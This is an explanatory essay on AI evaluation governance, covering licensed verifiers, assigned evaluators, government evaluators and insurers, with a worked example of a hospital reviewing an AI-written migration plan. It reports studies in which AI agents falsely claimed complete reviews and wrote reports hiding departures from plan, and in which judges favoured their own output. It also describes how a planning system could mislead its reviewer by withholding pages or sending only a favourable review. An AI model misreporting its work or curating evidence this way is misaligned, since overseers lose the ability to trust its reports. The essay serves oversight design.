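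However, calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' real names slightly weakened self-preference, perhaps because a name affects a judge differently from the words "your own". A planning system that writes its reviewer's instructions could therefore affect the verdict by how it describes the plan's author.

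When an AI system chooses who reviews its plan, the most relevant question is whether a reviewer overlooks specific failures in its own work or a related model's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this with computer programs that had objectively passed or failed each test. When a program had failed a test, the two Claude judges were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to mark it as passed if they had written the program themselves as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, but it judged 97 percent of all tests correctly, so this ratio compares two uncommon mistakes. Two of the twelve judges showed no such bias, and on a set of simpler instructions the bias was clear in only two judges.

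A model that wrote a program from a wrong interpretation of the task may apply the same interpretation when it judges the program. That would produce this pattern without any favoritism, but the result would still be bad for the hospital. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A reviewer from a different company is not necessarily independent. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favored models trained on their output, with an average bias score of 23.6 percent. The score was 8.9 percent when the training data came from a model closely related to the judge and 2.8 percent when it came from a more distant one in the same family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend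 continues, it will be easier to remove favoritism than shared mistakes by choosing an unrelated reviewer.

### Controlling what the reviewer sees

The board could choose an excellent reviewer and still get a misleading critique if the planning system decides what the reviewer sees. Suppose the admission that nobody has tested the fallback is on page 310, and the planning system gives the reviewer a 40-page extract that leaves it out. The reviewer could then honestly report that it found no serious problem.

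In experiments, AI agents have often given misleading accounts of their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to review sets of files short enough to read in full. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, the final report claimed to be complete or did not mention the gap. The 80.4 percent figure depends partly on the accuracy of an AI judge that classified the reports, but the count of unopened files comes directly from records of what each agent did.

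Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. For the hospital, a reviewer's claim to have read the whole plan is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks which pages it opened.

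Summaries of finished work can also hide changes to the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of their actions and found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report shifted back toward that plan. If the hospital's planning system also reported on progress, the board could believe the project was on schedule when the system had already changed the plan. The agents gave misleading reports without any apparent reward, so these findings don't show that agents withhold evidence to win approval.

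A planning system may also get to answer its critic. Rohit Krishnan found in 2026 that AI auditors sometimes softened a correct verdict after hearing the audited system's reply, as he describes in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*

### Where the comparison with rating agencies fails

An AI reviewer earns no fee, has no bonus tied to market share and has no career at a firm that depends on a few large banks. It therefore has no automatic reason to inflate a verdict. Its behavior depends on how its developer trained and selected it, so the catering model applies more directly to the developer than to the reviewer.

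People can also test an AI reviewer far more thoroughly than a rating agency. The hospital could give it 100 plans with known flaws and say they came from the same planning system, then give the same plans to a fresh copy and say they came from a competitor. If the reviewer caught 60 of the flaws in the first test and 80 in the second, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. A Moody's committee can't repeat a rating without remembering the first one, and AAA defaults are usually too rare to test its ratings well. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, though, and a reviewer might behave differently if it could recognize the test.

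A computer system can also record every draft it wrote and every critic it consulted. If a hospital knew that the summary it received was the best of ten, it could ask to see all ten or give the summary less weight. Bond investors usually could not discount ratings in this way.

Other differences make the problem worse. A rating cost a CDO's issuer roughly $500,000, while one more summary costs the planning system almost nothing. If the impressions followed the same bell curve, the best of 100 drafts would be 20 points too favorable instead of 12. The hospital can also buy extra opinions cheaply, but they help less when reviewers make similar errors. Averaging ten independent reviews would cut a typical error of 8 points to 2.5, but with a correlation of 0.75 between the reviewers' errors, it would only fall to about 7.

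A reviewer model has no reputation or liability of its own. S&P's managers knew that the company could lose customers, pay a fine or be temporarily banned from a market. A model cannot pay damages, and its developer can replace it with a new version that has no record. Any deterrent has to work through the developer, which may have supplied both the planning system and the reviewer. The same reviewer might also assess plans for thousands of hospitals, so a type of flaw that it misses could affect all of them before the first project fails.

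## Proposals for who should choose and pay AI evaluators

Any system of AI evaluation must specify who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sees the result and who bears the consequences of a wrong assessment. The table compares four proposals. The row on licensed evaluators is based on the July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that has since changed.

| Proposal | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sees the full result | Who bears the cost of a wrong assessment | Tried? |
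|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private evaluators | Developer, from those with a license | Usually the developer | Government and developer at the same time | Evaluator can lose its license | Connecticut has enacted a pilot |
| Evaluators assigned by a regulator | Regulator | All developers, through a common fund | Regulator and developer | Evaluator can lose pay or future work | For factory audits, not for AI |
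| Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Government | Government | Developer, if its model harms others | In banking, not in this form for AI |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Insurer, up to the policy limit | For drivers, not for advanced AI |

### Licensed evaluators that developers hire

Under the most popular plan, the government sets a level of safety and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify that developers meet it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of the plan, traces it to Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Ball, a policy analyst, argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit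 Fathom turned it into model legislation.

Supporters of private evaluators argue that legislators understand advanced AI much less than developers do, and that a detailed rule may be out of date within a year. They say private evaluators could hire specialists and change their tests faster than a government agency could, and that competition would give them a reason to improve.

States have moved first. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has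 ordered a study.

Legal protection gives developers a reason to get certified, but it also makes a certificate valuable whether or not it is accurate, as capital rules did for AAA ratings. Suppose each of five honest IVOs has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious weakness. If their errors are independent, a developer that could consult all five would have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that missed it. Connecticut's partial protection makes a lenient certificate less valuable than SB 813 would have, but developers could still look for one.

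The most detailed federal version is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text requires developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are adequate. A developer that follows a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the IVO's evaluation.

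The developer may pay its annual auditor but may not tie the fee to the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic that would similarly let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also give evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the government. These payment rules would remove the problem rating agencies had when they earned a fee only if the bank liked the rating, though a strict evaluator could still lose the next contract.

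The July text deals better with secrecy. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore could not drop the IVO after seeing a bad report and keep the finding from the government, as a bank could with a shadow rating. The report must also describe any important limits on what the IVO was able to see. The annual audit has weaker protection because the developer receives the report first and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

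The main objection, made by AI Frontiers, is that developers would still typically choose and pay their IVOs, giving the IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act holds developers and IVOs to a single public standard and lets the government revoke an IVO's license. Under the July text, an IVO loses its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. It can keep the license if it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make.

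This is a stronger penalty than rating agencies faced, but it works only if someone discovers the failure. Waiting for a disaster would defeat the purpose, since the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The government could investigate earlier, but it would need the expertise that IVOs are supposed to supply. If there were only two or three IVOs, the government might also hesitate to close one. An IVO worried about its license could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, much as rating agencies gave more false warnings after Dodd-Frank increased their liability.

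Fathom has partly conceded the point about competition. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that evaluation should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. It leaves open whether there should be only one independent verification organization (IVO). A single IVO would prevent AI developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but nobody would be in a position to show that it was too lenient.

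By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards. That leaves more to the judgment of evaluators whom the developers hire. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If that approval depended heavily on the IVO's report, a company would have far more to gain from a lenient report than it does today.

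### Evaluators that a regulator assigns

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed auditing in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. They concluded that AI auditors would need to be selected and paid independently, and would also need access, clear standards and published reports. They warned that a company that controls publication can distort even the work of a consultant it hires, and cited the conflicting accounts of an audit commissioned by the hiring-software company HireVue.

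A regulator could make evaluators independent of developers by assigning one to each developer and paying it from a fund to which all developers contribute. Evaluators would then not risk losing clients by being strict. This arrangement has the best experimental support, which comes from the Gujarat trial, though that trial also included back-checks.

Choosing AI evaluators at random could give the hardest job to a firm that cannot do it. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could take a standard smoke reading, but few organizations can tell whether an advanced model is deceiving its developer. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A regulator might have the same difficulty.

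It could limit the draw to evaluators that pass a practical test, such as finding faults the regulator has planted in a model. Assignments could last several years to give evaluators time to learn how a company works. A common fund could also attract more evaluators, because a new firm would not need to win over one of a handful of developers to earn income. The fund would still need to drop evaluators that did poor work.

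Developers may also object to opening their most valuable secrets to an organization they did not choose. Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they examined gives auditors some way to see confidential information. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict its annual auditor's copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The same rules could protect a developer's secrets when the evaluator is assigned. A developer with a specific concern, such as an evaluator's ties to a competitor, could ask the regulator for a replacement but not choose it.

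Assignment also gives the regulator a lot of influence over what evaluators look for, and regulators can miss things. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not compare its accuracy across demographic groups, until outside researchers drew attention to the problem. NIST then found that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Assigned evaluators would therefore need freedom to look beyond their instructions, and outside researchers would still be useful.

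### Rules about conflicts of interest

Some reforms would let developers keep hiring their evaluators but restrict whom they could hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and for standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. It also calls for cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to please it, and one who recently worked there may be judging a former team's work.

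The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, so some of the organizations these rules would bind helped write them. The paper also calls for urgent study of ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients.

The rules should also limit evaluators' side work. Indian rating agencies rated companies slightly more generously when those companies also bought their advice. An AI evaluator could earn more from selling a developer safety software or consulting than from evaluating that developer. A ban on such sales would be simpler to enforce than a promise that the income has no influence.

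Strict independence rules could exclude many of the available evaluators. Fathom reports that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might assess. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being purely independent is "nearly impossible" at present. A long cooling-off period would also exclude some of the people who best understand a company's models.

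Narrower rules would exclude fewer people. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could evaluate Google's models immediately but would have to wait two years to evaluate OpenAI's. Brundage and colleagues also suggest consortia and subcontracting, so that a firm without a conflict could lead an evaluation and bring in specialists for parts of it. The July FRONTIER text allows IVOs to subcontract but holds subcontractors to the same conflict-of-interest rules.

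Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to adopt and probably the weakest. Bond investors knew that issuers paid for ratings, but they could not tell from this which ratings to distrust. A register of financial ties would be more useful if it also listed evaluations that a developer had started and then canceled, and if evaluators were free to explain the cancellations.

Even an evaluator with no conflicts may have to let the client help decide what counts as passing. Chowdhury says that in all her work she helps clients define what a good result is, because the field has no clear standards. That may produce a better test of an unusual product, but it also gives the client a chance to argue for an easier one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria. They also want a supervisory body, modeled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, that could withdraw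 the accreditation of auditors whose work was poor.

They also propose giving every audit one of four assurance levels, to show readers how far the auditor relied on the company's own claims. The best current practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a company could deceive even a fully independent evaluator.

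### Government evaluators inside companies

Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would evaluate AI models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a draft bill followed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

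These evaluators would not depend on a developer for fees, access or future contracts, and they could examine a model before its developer had committed to a release date. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A developer that misled the evaluators could then still have to pay for the harm, if it had enough money.

The draft goes further than ARI (2026), a September letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of advocacy groups. The coalition asked for mandatory standards set by the government and for independent audits, but did not say who should choose or pay the auditors. Depending on what "independent" means, an IVO could meet the demand for independent audits as well as a government employee could.

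The most serious doubt is whether the government could do the work. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that US regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms, and that one bill proposed 75 new positions at the Federal Trade Commission to help address this. They also found that the Food and Drug Administration had largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assessed AI medical devices. Even if government evaluators worked inside an AI company, they would add little if they could only check the developer's test results.

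The government could borrow specialists from universities and evaluation firms, while its own staff choose them and decide what they test. That would be quicker than training a new workforce, though the specialists would need the same conflict-of-interest rules as anyone else. Delay is already a problem with the draft. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

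Government evaluators may also be biased. After years in one company's offices, they may come to see its risks as its staff do. Moving evaluators between companies would help with this. Political bias is also possible. An administration that wants the country to lead in AI may not want to hear that the country's best model is unsafe, and an administration that dislikes a company may treat it more harshly. To help with this, an outside group could repeat a sample of the tests and report to Congress as well as to the administration.

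### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes legally requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's safety, or hire someone to do so, before setting the premium. If the assessment were too lenient, the insurer would charge too little and still have to pay any claims. Rating agencies did not have to cover losses on the bonds they rated.

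A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, written by someone who works for an AI insurance start-up, describes how insurers can act as private regulators. Car insurers offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims and allow lower premiums. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to a developer that controlled its models better. The developer would still choose its insurer and would probably prefer a cheap one, but an insurer that won business by ignoring danger would risk its own capital.

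However, insurers may not be able to price the risk. Suppose a developer's policy covers up to $10 billion in damage. If the chance of a disaster that large is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected claims are $10 million a year, and if it is 1 in 100, they are $100 million. Insurers would be slow to learn from claims which figure was right. With six developers and independent risks, the chance of no disaster in ten years is 94 percent at the lower rate and 55 percent at the higher one, so a lenient insurer could look like a good one for a decade.

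AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had already asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

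These problems mostly concern the many businesses that use AI. An insurer covering one of a few large developers could refuse to sell a policy until it had seen the company's records and tested its models. Because insurance would be mandatory, the developer could not go without it. CSIS also favors licensed IVOs, which could do this work for insurers. But the insurer would have to hire the IVO itself, or it would be relying on an opinion the developer had paid for.

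A second difficulty is that the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a disaster would cause $500 billion in damage but the policy pays only $10 billion. A careless assessment that raises the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000 costs the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims and everyone else $490 million in expected losses. The insurer therefore has some reason to be careful, but far less than the public would want.

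Trout (2024) would have the government cover these very large losses and charge each developer a mandatory fee based on its risk. This removes the private insurer's limit, but the government would have to estimate the risk itself, and Trout concedes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes making developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done, and watch each other more closely. Developers are better placed than an insurer to understand one another's risks, but competitors would be reluctant to share their secrets. An evaluator employed by the joint fund could inspect all of them without passing one developer's secrets to another.

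The mortgage crisis shows the limits of this approach. The bond insurers MBIA and Ambac put their own capital behind some of the CDOs sold before the crash, and they still backed securities full of bad mortgages. Insurance can discourage an assessor from being knowingly lenient, but it does much less to prevent a mistake that the developer, the assessor and the insurer all share.

### Choosing AI reviewers of plans

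A hospital board that asks an AI system to plan its move to new software faces the same choices about who should select and pay the plan's reviewer, though the review would cost much less. The board could choose an AI reviewer itself, but it may favor one that tends to agree with it and may not know how to compare models. Alternatively, a hospital association could test reviewers from several developers and assign one at random from those that passed. Hospitals would pay the association by subscription. Subscribers can want flattering results, as life insurers do with private ratings, but a hospital has less reason to because it is harmed if its plan fails.

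The hospital should pay for a separate reviewer even if the planning system comes with a free one. Otherwise the board may use the free reviewer by default, and the planning system's developer will have chosen the evaluator. The hospital could also hold back part of the reviewer's payment until the new software is running, to give the reviewer's developer a reason to care whether the plan works, although two years is a long wait for a product that changes every few months.

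Choosing the reviewer does little good if the planning system can discard the reviews. Suppose a reviewer notices the untested fallback 90 percent of the time. If the planning system can run the review ten times, and the errors are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one review will miss it, and the planning system could send the board only that review. If the board saw all ten, it would usually find that at least nine had raised the same objection.

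The hospital's own computers should keep the list of reviews, because AI agents often give incomplete accounts of their work. A busy board might not read ten reviews, but it could read a count of how many raised each serious objection. The board could also name the reviewer in advance and treat the first review of each draft as final. If the planners then changed the plan to address an objection, the board would see both the objection and the fix.

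The reviewer also needs the whole plan, including test results and abandoned alternatives, rather than an extract that the planning system prepared. Sharing all of it may expose security details or a supplier's confidential prices, so the review could run on the hospital's own computers and leave no copy with the reviewer's developer. A record of which pages the reviewer opened would show whether it had read the section on the fallback, but not whether it had understood it.

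Planted flaws can test whether a reviewer catches serious problems. Suppose a reviewer assesses 200 plans a year for members of the association, and the association secretly adds 20 more, each with one serious flaw. The association could require the reviewer to catch at least 15. A reviewer that catches 90 percent of such flaws would pass 99 percent of the time, and one that catches half would pass only 2 percent. The test should also include some sound plans, since a reviewer that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

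The association would have to replace the flaws regularly and keep them secret from the developers of both the planning systems and the reviewers, so that nobody could train a model to recognize them. Flaws from real failed projects would be harder to spot as tests than invented ones. The association would also need to identify each test plan before a hospital could act on it.

Researchers have tried parts of this system on AI agents, including planted flaws and records of which files an agent opened. The evidence for assigning the reviewer still comes from human auditors in Gujarat. The whole system would be fairly easy to test. The association could assign reviewers to some hospitals, let the planning systems choose them for the rest, and compare how many planted flaws reached each board.
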